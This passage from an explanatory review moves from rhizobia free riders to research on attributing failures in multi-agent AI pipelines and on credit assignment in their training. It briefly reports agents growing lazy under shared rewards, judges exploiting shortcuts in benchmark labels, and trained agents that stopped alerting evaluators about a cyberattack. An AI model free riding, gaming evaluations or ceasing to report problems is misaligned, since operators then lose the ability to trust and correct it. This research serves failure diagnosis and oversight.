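The cost k is harder to estimate, but precise responses do seem to weaken under stress. For example, the Fix+ advantage inside shared pea nodules weakened when aphids attacked. Bever reports that plants favoured the better fungus less in shade and in phosphorus-rich soil. Plants in phosphorus-rich soil also have less to gain from the fungus, so their weaker response need not mean that k is high.

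Free riders are hardest to deal with when they are rare. As in the earlier example with 1% uncooperative founders, a whole-nodule penalty may miss nearly half of them, but so few nodules are mixed that an individual plant would gain almost nothing from a more precise response. Any improvement in the soil's bacteria would also benefit neighbouring plants that had not contributed to it. A plant gains more from precision as the uncooperative strain spreads, but by then the strain is already well established.

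## Finding which component of an AI pipeline caused a failure

Operators face a similar problem with an AI pipeline, a system in which several component models contribute to one output. Suppose one model retrieves documents, a second writes an answer from them and a third checks the draft. An operator who sees only a wrong final answer is like a plant that senses only a nodule's total nitrogen. The operator can keep or replace all three models, but cannot tell which one failed.

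This is only an analogy. Models in a pipeline don't get sugar from the operator or reproduce, so the earlier results about how free riders spread don't apply to them. The operator also has an advantage over the plant, because a pipeline can keep a trace, the recorded sequence of messages and actions in one run.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made failure attribution a research problem of its own. The task is to read the trace of a failed run and identify the component responsible and the step where it went wrong. Most papers call the components agents, meaning language models with a role and often some tools.

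To find which component caused a failure, an operator has to record the run, decide what counts as the fault, attribute it to a component and a step, and then check whether that attribution is correct.

### Recording enough of the run

Suppose the pipeline in the invented example is asked how many people visited a museum in 2025. It returns 41,000, the figure for 2024, instead of the correct 48,000. A log of what each model wrote would show that the writer produced the wrong number, but it might not show whether the writer had received the 2025 report. If the writer had the report, it made the mistake, but if it didn't, the retriever may be at fault.

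Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, therefore recorded each component's input as well as its output. Their traces also include raw tool results, each component's instructions and available tools, and the design of the whole system. They collected this by placing a small program between the components and their language models. The program copied every request and response without altering the components.

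They then measured how much the extra information helps, using 220 failed runs from three systems. A model that could search the complete traces named the right component in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs, those figures fell to 56% and 19%, and with outputs alone, they were 54% and 17%. In both cases, the missing information reduced accuracy by more than a third for steps and by less than a fifth for components.

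Knowing the correct answer also helps locate the failure. When Chen and colleagues withheld it, accuracy fell from 66% to 59% for identifying the faulty component and from 30% to 26% for identifying the faulty step. An operator investigating a customer's complaint may have the correct answer, but an automatic monitor on a live system usually will not.

### The verdict depends on the definition of fault

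Suppose the complete trace of the museum run shows three mistakes. The retriever should have returned only the 2025 report, but it also returned the 2024 one. The writer confused the two and copied the older figure. The checker was instructed to compare every figure with its source, but it approved the draft without opening either report.

Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have reversed the failure. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If τ is the run as it happened and τ′ is the same run with one error corrected, that error is decisive when:

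Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

All three mistakes in the museum run meet this test. If the retriever had returned only the 2025 report, the writer would have found the right figure. The failure would also have been avoided if the writer had ignored the older report or the checker had sent the draft back. Under the rule that the earliest decisive error counts, the retriever is to blame because its mistake came first.

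The definition keeps everything before the corrected step unchanged and assumes that later steps adjust correctly. This favours identifying an early step as the cause, because the assumption also removes any unrelated later mistakes. When no single correction would make the run succeed, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) selects the step whose correction would most reduce the failure.

Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a writer makes a mistake that a later checker is supposed to catch, the run is still recoverable, so they would blame the checker for missing it. If the pipeline had no checker, they would blame the writer. Adding a component can therefore shift the blame even though the others behave exactly as before.

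A third kind of definition allows several faults. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) defines the full verdict as a list of faulty components, each with its faulty steps and types of error. *POIROT* (2026) also uses a vector that can mark more than one component. For the museum run, such a verdict would include all three models.

Verdicts about which component caused a failure need strict scoring, because otherwise a judge can do well by blaming every component. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed this on Aegis, a benchmark in which several agents can be at fault. With partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. But blaming every agent was exactly right in only 1.5% of runs, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

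A list of culprits doesn't show how much each contributed. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure this by the chance that a run will still succeed. If V₀ is that chance at the start and Vₜ is the chance after step t, the share of the failure that belongs to step t is:

share = (Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ) / V₀

The shares add up to one on a failed run, and a step that improves the chance of success has a negative share. Suppose the museum pipeline starts with an 80% chance of a right answer. The table compares the definitions using invented values for that chance after each mistake.

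| Mistake | Chance of success afterwards | Share of the failure | Earliest correctable error | Failure becomes inevitable | In the set of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever adds the 2024 report | 70% | 12.5% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writer copies the 2024 figure | 20% | 62.5% | No | No | Yes |
| Checker approves the draft | 0% | 25% | No | Yes | Yes |

The writer component did most of the damage, but it is not the cause under either definition that allows only one. An operator should therefore choose a definition before comparing methods, since a method can score badly just because its designers used a different one.

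### Asking a model to read the trace

To test automatic attribution, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. Of these runs, 126 came from systems that an algorithm had assembled, each for a single question, and their traces have at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand, and their traces have up to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the decisive error in every run.

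The researchers tried three ways of prompting a model to find the error. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole trace and names a component and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers an error. In binary search, it decides which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

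With GPT-4o as the judge, all-at-once was best at naming the component, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Step-by-step was best at naming the step, but averaged only 14.2%. On the short traces, all-at-once was worse at naming the step than random guessing, which would be right 19% of the time.

Combining the all-at-once and step-by-step methods raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 7.9% to 12.3%. The model first named a component from the whole trace, then went step by step through only that component's actions. This used almost nine times as much text as the all-at-once method alone.

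Newer models have improved on these figures without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several recent models on part of Who&When. Claude Opus 5 named the right component in 82% of the Magentic-One runs and 67% of the other runs. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs, at 39%.

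These tests were small. The percentages are consistent with 28 Magentic-One runs and 63 others, so the 82% would be 23 of the 28, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 92%. Across both groups, Opus 5 would have named the right component about 71% of the time.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell as traces got longer, and all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in traces of 93 to 130 steps. But across the Magentic-One runs, every method correctly identified the component that most often caused failures. An operator with many failed runs may therefore learn which component to examine first, even if the methods are wrong about many individual runs.

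### Following an error through the run

An error can pass through many later steps before anyone notices it. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact or misdirected message can set off further failures that hide the original cause. A judge that looks for the most obvious mistake may then blame a component that only repeated what it received.

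Methods based on dependency graphs try to avoid this by recording which earlier results each step used. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with formal links, such as the one between a tool request and its reply. A model then adds links based on content, for example between a calculation and the earlier search that supplied one of its numbers. The model uses these links to list every step that may have broken the task's requirements.

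The model next follows each suspected step back to its sources and forward to its effects, noting whether later steps adopted, worsened or corrected the mistake. Finally, it compares the suspected steps by judging whether a correct alternative was available at each one and whether taking it would have turned the failure into a success. If a trace is too long to read at once, the model reads one segment in full along with summaries of the rest.

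In one Who&When run, agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved one of the rankings at step 12, another compared the two at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The links between these steps show that step 19 only repeated an earlier result. The table from step 12 contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, but the agent at step 16 left it out. Deng and colleagues' method attributed the failure to step 16, as the human experts had.

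Over all 184 Who&When runs, the method with GLM-5.2 identified the right component in 72.3% and the right step in 52.7%. With the all-at-once prompt, the same model identified the right component in 62.5% and the right step in 17.9%. The graph therefore improved accuracy much more for the step than for the component. The method's component accuracy is only slightly higher than the 71% for Opus 5 with a plain prompt, although the two tests used different runs.

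Knowing that one step used another's output does not show which of them was wrong. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. The agent would have depended on the program's output in the same way if the program had made the error.

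Guo and colleagues therefore have a model judge whether the receiving agent in each important handoff used its source faithfully, introduced a new error, passed on an old one or repaired it. In four sets of runs, using the links alone gave mixed results, while adding these judgements raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Across 1,228 failed runs in five sets, the complete method beat all-at-once prompting by 2.2 to 11.1 points.

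Agents may repeat the same unsuccessful search until they run out of steps, a failure that does not spread from one step to the next. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, look for such loops separately and blame the step that started or sustained them. Removing this part of their method reduced step accuracy from 50% to 33% on the algorithm-built systems but barely changed it on the Magentic-One runs. Their step accuracy held up fairly well on long traces, but they were less successful at identifying the component at fault in some of them.

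### Training a model on past failures

Jiang and colleagues train a network on traces whose faults are already known. They first convert the text of each step into a list of numbers, which the network then adjusts using the steps before and after it. The network processes earlier and later steps separately, because earlier steps help show whether an action made sense and later ones show its effects.

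The network also combines each agent's steps into a profile, which it uses to adjust how it evaluates the individual steps. An action that is normal for a web searcher may be suspicious for a checker. Two classifiers then estimate how likely each agent and each step is to have caused the failure.

On TracerTraj, a collection of failures with automatically generated labels, this method identified the right agent in 81.0% of runs and the right step in 63.3%. The best earlier trained method reached 75.2% and 52.7%, and all-at-once prompting reached 59.8% and 20.5%. The next table compares these results with the others.

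| Method | Test runs | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best prompt for each task | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, graph and loops | Who&When | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues, graph | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, graph | Who&When Pro (text) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, trained network | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |
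| Chen and colleagues, model that searches complete traces | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |

The figures for Liao and colleagues are averages of their two groups of runs, weighted by size. Differences between rows reflect the base model and the test runs as well as the method. This is clearest for Deng and colleagues, whose step accuracy with the same model and method was 28 points higher on Who&When Pro than on Who&When.

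Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs with artificial errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the dataset's makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. They therefore know which step caused each failure without needing experts to work it out. But an inserted error can differ from a natural one in ways that reveal it was inserted.

Xu and Gao found such clues in two of the eight systems that supplied the text runs. A simple classifier that read each step of the agent's reasoning in isolation picked out the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of the systems, a text game, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs.

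Language models that Xu and Gao trained on the game's labels scored almost 100%, but they lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most nine. These results mainly cast doubt on trained methods. Deng and colleagues did not train their model on the labels, so their 80.3% may depend little on these clues, but Xu and Gao did not test that method.

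Scores on artificial errors may also be a poor guide to performance on natural ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier given only the words of the current step tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. On natural failures alone, the classifier found 20.0% of the errors, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. Operators considering a trained method should test it on natural failures from their own pipeline.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models' internal activity contains more information about the faulty step than their answers do. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small language models as the models processed a trace. For one model, the classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short Who&When traces, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. However, only the classifier was trained on labelled failures, so some of its advantage may come from regularities in the labels,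 like those Xu and Gao found.

### When experts disagree about the fault

The cause of a natural failure isn't known in advance, so benchmarks of such failures depend on human judgement. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent a total of 84 hours on it, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so the published labels don't show which cases were doubtful.

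In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the disagreements between their expert annotators. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the marked steps, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one.

According to In and colleagues, experts disagree about which step caused a failure because they have different ideas of how the system should have done the task. If an agent writes a program before searching the web, an expert who expected it to search first will call that a mistake, while another will accept it and blame a later step. The researchers argue that a benchmark with one permitted answer counts reasonable verdicts as wrong.

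Part of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, which left each expert to decide what counts as a fault. Agreement was much better in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where three annotators per run looked for the earliest mistake responsible for the failure and ignored mistakes that later steps had repaired. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 on 400 runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on 86 coding runs averaging 120 steps. Long traces are harder to agree on, even with a clear definition.

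In and colleagues propose ranking the suspect steps by how many judges name them. An operator can get such a ranking by prompting one model several times or by prompting several models. On the Magentic-One runs, the best single model scored 0.44 for agreement with the experts' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and a random ranking scored 0.13. Combining three different models raised this to 0.50. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks understated how well language models attribute failures, and they may be right. But a ranking that scores 0.50 still differs from the experts' in many places, and agreement with experts does not prove that a step caused the failure.

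### Checking a verdict by restarting the run

A more direct check is to restart the run just before and just after the suspected step. If that step caused the failure, the run should succeed more often from the earlier point. Shen and colleagues did this for a coding agent on real software problems. They rebuilt the agent's working state at many points in 47 failed runs, let it continue repeatedly from each point, and counted how often it solved the problem.

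Four OpenAI models read the same traces and marked the first mistake. Only seven of their 188 answers matched the step where the chance of success fell most. For 66% of the labels, the measured chance did not fall. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human annotator wrongly flagged only one of those runs. However, the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten human labels that the researchers could test.

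These comparisons are noisy. The researchers typically restarted the agent 16 times on each side of a labelled step. If the true chance of success is near one half, the measured difference has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so a modest drop can easily be missed. Locating the largest drop is also unreliable. In simulations based on the measured runs, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time. The low match rate is therefore partly due to measurement error.

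In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. The agent's chance of success fell over several steps, so a label that names only one of them will be somewhat arbitrary. Shen and colleagues could more reliably find the point of no return, which they define as the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15% with 95% confidence. Eight failures in eight restarts do not establish this, because the true chance of success could still be as high as 25%. With 24 failures in 24 restarts, the upper limit is about 10%.

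Measuring a whole run took 331 restarts on average, but checking one verdict can take far fewer. In the museum example, the chance of success fell from 70% to 20% when the writer copied the wrong figure. If the operator restarted the run 16 times from before that step and 16 times from after it, they would expect about 11 successes in the first set and three in the second, a difference that would rarely arise by luck. The retriever's mistake lowered the chance of success only from 80% to 70%, so the operator would need about 290 restarts on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

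Restarts also require a run that the operator can reproduce. Shen and colleagues could reproduce 70 of 94 runs and discarded the other 24, whose programs printed values that changed each time. A pipeline that reads live web pages would be harder to reproduce. Shen and colleagues also used a single agent in each run, so their results apply to steps rather than components. To divide credit between components, the operator has to replace one of them and rerun the pipeline.

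## Dividing credit among AI components and acting on it

An operator can measure how much a component adds to an AI pipeline by running many tasks with and without it, or with a replacement, and comparing the results. The trace of a failed run usually shows only which components might have caused the failure. A plant has no comparable test, because it cannot regrow a nodule without one of its strains to see how much ammonia that strain supplied.

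For the benchmark in *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting on mistakes, and ran each on a weak default model. They then substituted the model under test in all 16 combinations of modules and recorded how often the agent succeeded at tasks such as shopping and theorem proving.

### Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value

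Suppose an operator does the same with a retriever, a writer and a checker. The table gives invented percentage-point gains in success rate over a pipeline made entirely of default components.

| Components that replace their defaults | Gain |
|---|---|
| Retriever | 10 |
| Writer | 20 |
| Checker | 0 |
| Retriever and writer | 50 |
| Retriever and checker | 10 |
| Writer and checker | 30 |
| All three | 60 |

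A component's leave-one-out credit is how much the pipeline's gain falls when the operator replaces that component with its default and keeps the others. The retriever gets 60 − 30 = 30, the writer 60 − 10 = 50 and the checker 60 − 50 = 10. These credits add up to 90, although the pipeline gained only 60.

The excess arises because some components help each other. The retriever alone adds 10 points and the writer alone adds 20, but together they add 50, a bonus of 20. The writer and the checker have a bonus of 10. Removing either member of a pair loses the pair's whole bonus, so leave-one-out credit counts all 30 bonus points twice.

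The Shapley value divides the total without counting anything twice. *Compositional RL* (2026) describes calculating it by introducing the components one at a time, recording how much each adds to the total, and averaging each component's amounts over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Retriever adds | Writer adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, writer, checker | 10 | 40 | 10 |
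| Retriever, checker, writer | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Writer, retriever, checker | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Writer, checker, retriever | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Checker, retriever, writer | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Checker, writer, retriever | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **20** | **35** | **5** |

The three averages add up to 60. Each pair's bonus has been split down the middle, so the writer gets its own 20 points, half of the 20 it shares with the retriever and half of the 10 it shares with the checker. For n components, the general formula is:

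φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the gain from a set of components S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out component i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. *Compositional RL* notes that this is the only rule with all four of these properties: the credits sum to the total, interchangeable components get equal credit, a component that never changes the result gets none, and credits from separate sets of tasks add up.

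The two measures differ most when one component duplicates another. Suppose a pipeline has two retrievers that find the same documents, and it scores 40 points higher with either or both than with neither. Each has a leave-one-out credit of zero, because removing it alone doesn't change the score. An operator who removed both on that evidence would lose all 40 points. The Shapley value gives each retriever 20 points, which could wrongly suggest that removing just one would lower the score. Leave-one-out credit is the better guide to a single removal, provided the operator measures again before making the next one, while the Shapley value is better for dividing up a total, for example to pay the components' suppliers.

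Neither measure can predict what every combination will do. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) proved in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that once components interact, no assignment of one number to each component can add up to the right value for every group. In the example, the retriever's and writer's Shapley credits sum to 55, but together they gain 50 without the checker.

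Interactions of this kind are common in practice. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) measured all 32 combinations of five instruction components for an agent and found 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one. It concludes that choosing components one at a time is unreliable. An operator using that method would test the checker alone and discard it, even though it adds 10 points to the finished pipeline. The pattern of interference between components also reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one, so credit measured with one model may not hold for another.

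### Cost, chance and the choice of replacement

Exact Shapley credit for n components requires 2ⁿ versions of the pipeline, which means eight for three components and 1,024 for ten. Leave-one-out credit requires only n + 1. Researchers therefore often use a measure that needs less computation, and readers cannot always tell from a method's name which measure it uses. The formula in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives leave-one-out credit, because it compares the full run with a run in which one worker's contribution is masked. Two workers who found the same fact could therefore both get nothing. Yet the paper calls its credit Shapley-based, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes the method as sampling groups of agents.

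*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to avoid reruns by assigning credit from the content of a single completed run. It checks this method against the Shapley value in a medical workflow where three agents solve separate parts of a problem without affecting one another. This is the easiest case to test, because without interactions a component's solo gain, leave-one-out credit and Shapley value are equal.

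Random variation between runs also makes these credits uncertain. Suppose the operator can do 800 runs and success rates are near one half. If the runs are divided among the four versions needed for leave-one-out credit, the checker's credit is 10 points with a standard error of 5. If they are divided among all eight combinations, its Shapley credit is 5 points with a standard error of 3.7. Only the leave-one-out credit is distinguishable from zero, and only barely. Using the same tasks for every version reduces these errors, since a hard task tends to lower all the scores together.

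*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports such small differences in a real system. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and another, the Solver, gives the final answer. When the researchers removed the Thinker from three trained pairs, accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points. A fall of 1.4 points is only seven problems, and each figure comes from a single run.

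Li and colleagues could not measure the Solver this way, because without it there would be no answer to mark. They instead gave the Solver a reward that combined the pair's result with its own result alone. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing modules instead of deleting them, but the credit then depends on the replacement. If the default writer in the example were nearly as good as the current one, the current writer's leave-one-out credit would fall from 50 points to almost nothing, even though its work had not changed.

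Ben-Gal and Tong describe another option, which they call retention. It compares the result of a component's output in one run with the average result of the outputs the component might have produced. This works even for pipelines that fail when a part is missing. But the credit averages zero over many runs by construction, so an excellent writer and a useless one would both end up with about zero. Retention can identify unusually good or bad outputs, which is useful in training, but it cannot help an operator decide whether to keep the writer.

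### Training several models on one reward

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks many times and makes the outputs that earned high rewards more likely. When several models work together, the simplest method is to give each one the same reward, based on the joint result. This reinforces a component that contributed nothing as much as one that did all the work.

Researchers worked on dividing credit among agents long before language models. Difference rewards give each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. Counterfactual baselines compare the action an agent took with the average of the actions it could have taken. Ben-Gal and Tong point out that language models have far too many possible outputs to average over, and that rerunning them takes a lot of compute. Recent methods are mostly attempts to get similar information with less compute.

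The clearest evidence that a component can stop contributing under a shared reward comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. They studied an existing system in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. As training went on, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or copied the planner. The researchers measured its influence by hiding each of its steps from the model and recording how much the predictions for the next step changed. This influence fell almost to zero, and accuracy on a maths benchmark fell slightly, from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.

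The shared reward was only part of the cause. The training method also divided each run's update by its number of turns, so each turn had a weight of one half in a two-turn run and one quarter in a four-turn run. If both runs succeeded, training reinforced each turn of the shorter one more strongly. Runs with a lazy agent tended to be short, so the method unintentionally favoured laziness.

Removing this division helped, and so did giving extra credit to influential steps. With both changes, and a way for the reasoning agent to discard bad work and restart, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 58.4%. A single model trained alone scored 55.1%. The measure of influence is imperfect because a misleading message can change the next step as much as a helpful one.

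A shared reward can also make components do too much. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents search a shared set of documents for contradictory statements. Each team submitted every pair of statements that any member had reported. The next table shows the results before training and after 40 training steps with each of three kinds of reward.

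| Reward | Reported pairs that were correct | Contradictions found |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| Each agent's own success | 12.2% | 5.5% |
| Team result | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| Shapley credit | 58.4% | 9.2% |

Under the team reward, a careless agent could add wrong pairs and share the penalty with everyone. Shapley credit penalized the agents that reported each wrong pair and split the credit for each correct pair among the agents that found it. It was also easy to calculate, because the researchers could score the combined reports of any subset of agents without running the models again. This method assumes that an agent would have reported the same pairs without its teammates' messages. He and colleagues also passed part of each agent's credit to the teammates it cited and kept some of the team reward, so the result is evidence for that mixture more than for the Shapley value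 alone.

The table also shows that rewarding agents for their own success is not a safe alternative. *s³* (2026) uses individual rewards as a comparison in a task where a team looks for an exit. The attempt ends when one agent gets out, so at most one agent earns a reward, and a teammate that had ruled out the wrong routes would get nothing. Ben-Gal and Tong describe a router that chooses between two agents' answers and picks the first agent's 80% of the time. If both answers are correct, rewarding only the chosen agent gives the first an average reward of 0.8, although removing it would not make the system perform worse.

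Gains from individual credit have been smaller elsewhere. On the 500 maths problems, Li and colleagues' leave-one-out credit beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points with all four models in their main comparison. On a set of competition problems, it ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, individual credit cut the share of harmful workers only from 5.48% to 4.40%.

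Team size may explain some of these differences. Ben-Gal and Tong showed that a shared reward moves each agent's training in the right direction on average, but every update also includes noise from all the other agents. With three agents, their credit methods did no better than a shared reward. With nine, agents trained on a form of leave-one-out credit beat matched copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one training speed, four of ten copies trained on the shared reward became clearly worse than an untrained model, while none of those trained on individual credit did. But a router picked one of the nine answers at random, so these agents never built on each other's work.

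There is also strong evidence that a shared reward can be enough. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of a chief executive and the specialists it hires, up to nine agents in all, and gave every agent the same reward. Over 200 training steps, the average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

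Some of the specialists may not have contributed to that success. The training penalised teams that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed, so a team's size is weak evidence of how many agents it needed. Letting a single agent think for longer also recovered about four fifths of the teams' advantage. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of runs to overcome the noise, and they doubt that the method alone would work for hundreds of agents. They offer it as a baseline for later methods, so whether crediting each agent separately would have worked better is still an open question.

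### When only the joint result is visible

Bengt Holmström analysed the human version of this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose four people work on a joint project and nobody can observe how hard each one works. A person who puts in effort e adds e to the output and bears a cost of e²/2. The team does best when each person's effort is 1, because any further effort costs more than it adds to the output.

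If the four share the output equally, each keeps only a quarter of what they add. A member then chooses e to maximise:

e/4 − e²/2

The best choice is e = 0.25. Total output is 1 instead of 4, and after subtracting the cost of effort the team is left with 0.875 instead of 2.

Unequal shares cannot solve this, because a member will choose an effort of 1 only if they receive the full value of anything they add, and four people cannot all receive the full value of the same output. Holmström proved that when only the joint output is visible, no rule that always divides all of it among the members can make efficient effort a stable outcome.

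A group penalty can give each member a reason to work, because it sometimes withholds the output. Suppose four members each receive a quarter of the output if the total reaches 4, and nothing otherwise. If the other three each put in an effort of 1, the fourth can do the same and receive 1, for a net gain of 0.5 after subtracting 0.5 for its effort. With any smaller effort it receives nothing, so working is the better choice.

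This solution is fragile. Someone outside the team has to keep the withheld output, because the members would otherwise prefer to share it. If everyone does nothing, no member gains by starting to work, because a member working alone would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to receive a payment of 1. If one member unexpectedly fails after the other three have worked, each of those three has spent 0.5 and gets nothing.

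Training AI components avoids Holmström's problem because a reward in training is only a number, so an operator can give the full reward to all four components at once. Each component's training then reflects the full value of what it adds, which is why a shared reward can be right on average despite its noise. Splitting a fixed reward among the components would bring the problem back. Holmström's result applies more directly to companies that supply components for the same pipeline and divide the revenue, since each decides how much to spend on its own part.

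### Acting on the whole pipeline

If an operator cannot tell which component failed, it may still make sense to act on all the components. Switching off a dangerous pipeline stops the harm whatever the cause. Reverting to the last working version is also sensible when the failure began after an update, although this discards any improvements the update made.

In training, penalizing the whole pipeline is most useful when one component can correct another. The penalty can push a checker to catch more of the writer's mistakes. It does little to improve a retriever that finishes before the writer starts, and it may discourage good searches.

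Suppose the checker in this example breaks and becomes no better than its default, so the pipeline's gain falls from 60 points to 50. An operator who replaces all three components with defaults loses the remaining 50 points and discards a retriever and writer that still work. Similarly, a fig tree harms a pollen-carrying wasp when it starves the wasp's fig because too few of the flowers received pollen. By replacing one component at a time, the operator would have found the fault and kept most of the gain.

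When reruns are impossible, an operator could have the components assess one another. Li and colleagues tested this by having the Thinker and the Solver score themselves and each other. The scores could shift each model's reward only slightly, so both still received a negative reward for a wrong answer. With one model, this scoring did as well as a shared reward on the 500 maths problems, better on the competition problems and worse on another set. The researchers warn that such scores can be noisy or exploitable.

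Components can also discourage free riding by punishing one another, as the male cleaner fish may do. Zarov and colleagues had their trained model play a game in which agents choose how much to contribute to a common fund. Without punishment, average contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had, fell to 31% later in training and ended at around half. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. A game with explicit contributions is much simpler than a real task, where an agent first has to notice that another has done too little.

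An operator also can't count on components to report problems. In one of Zarov and colleagues' simulations, other agents pressed the trained agents to join a cyberattack. The trained agents kept refusing, but the share of runs in which any of them alerted the evaluation team fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end. The researchers suspect the alerts stopped because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they did not test this.

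### Components do not reproduce inside the pipeline

A pipeline component changes only when someone retrains or replaces it. A useless checker can stay in place for years when the writer it checks is good, but it spreads only if people copy it into other pipelines.

Training is the closest parallel to reproduction. Zarov and colleagues compare their model's weights to a gene pool, because training reinforces the roles and actions that succeed. But all their agents share the same weights, as do the planner and the lazy reasoning agent in Zhang and colleagues' study, so there is no separate cheater that gains at its partner's expense. Laziness is how one model behaves in one role, and an operator can correct it by changing the training method, as Zhang and colleagues did.

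Operators can also act much faster than hosts, but Qi and colleagues observe that existing systems rarely turn a diagnosis into a change of structure. Each change also makes earlier measurements less reliable. *TeamTR* (2026) shows that retraining one component alters the text that the others receive, so their old training runs no longer match current conditions. It therefore collects new runs after every update. Credit also needs to be measured again after each update. In the example, with the default checker in place, the retriever adds 10 points beside the default writer and 50 − 20 = 30 beside the better one, so replacing the writer changes the retriever's contribution even if the retriever stays the same.
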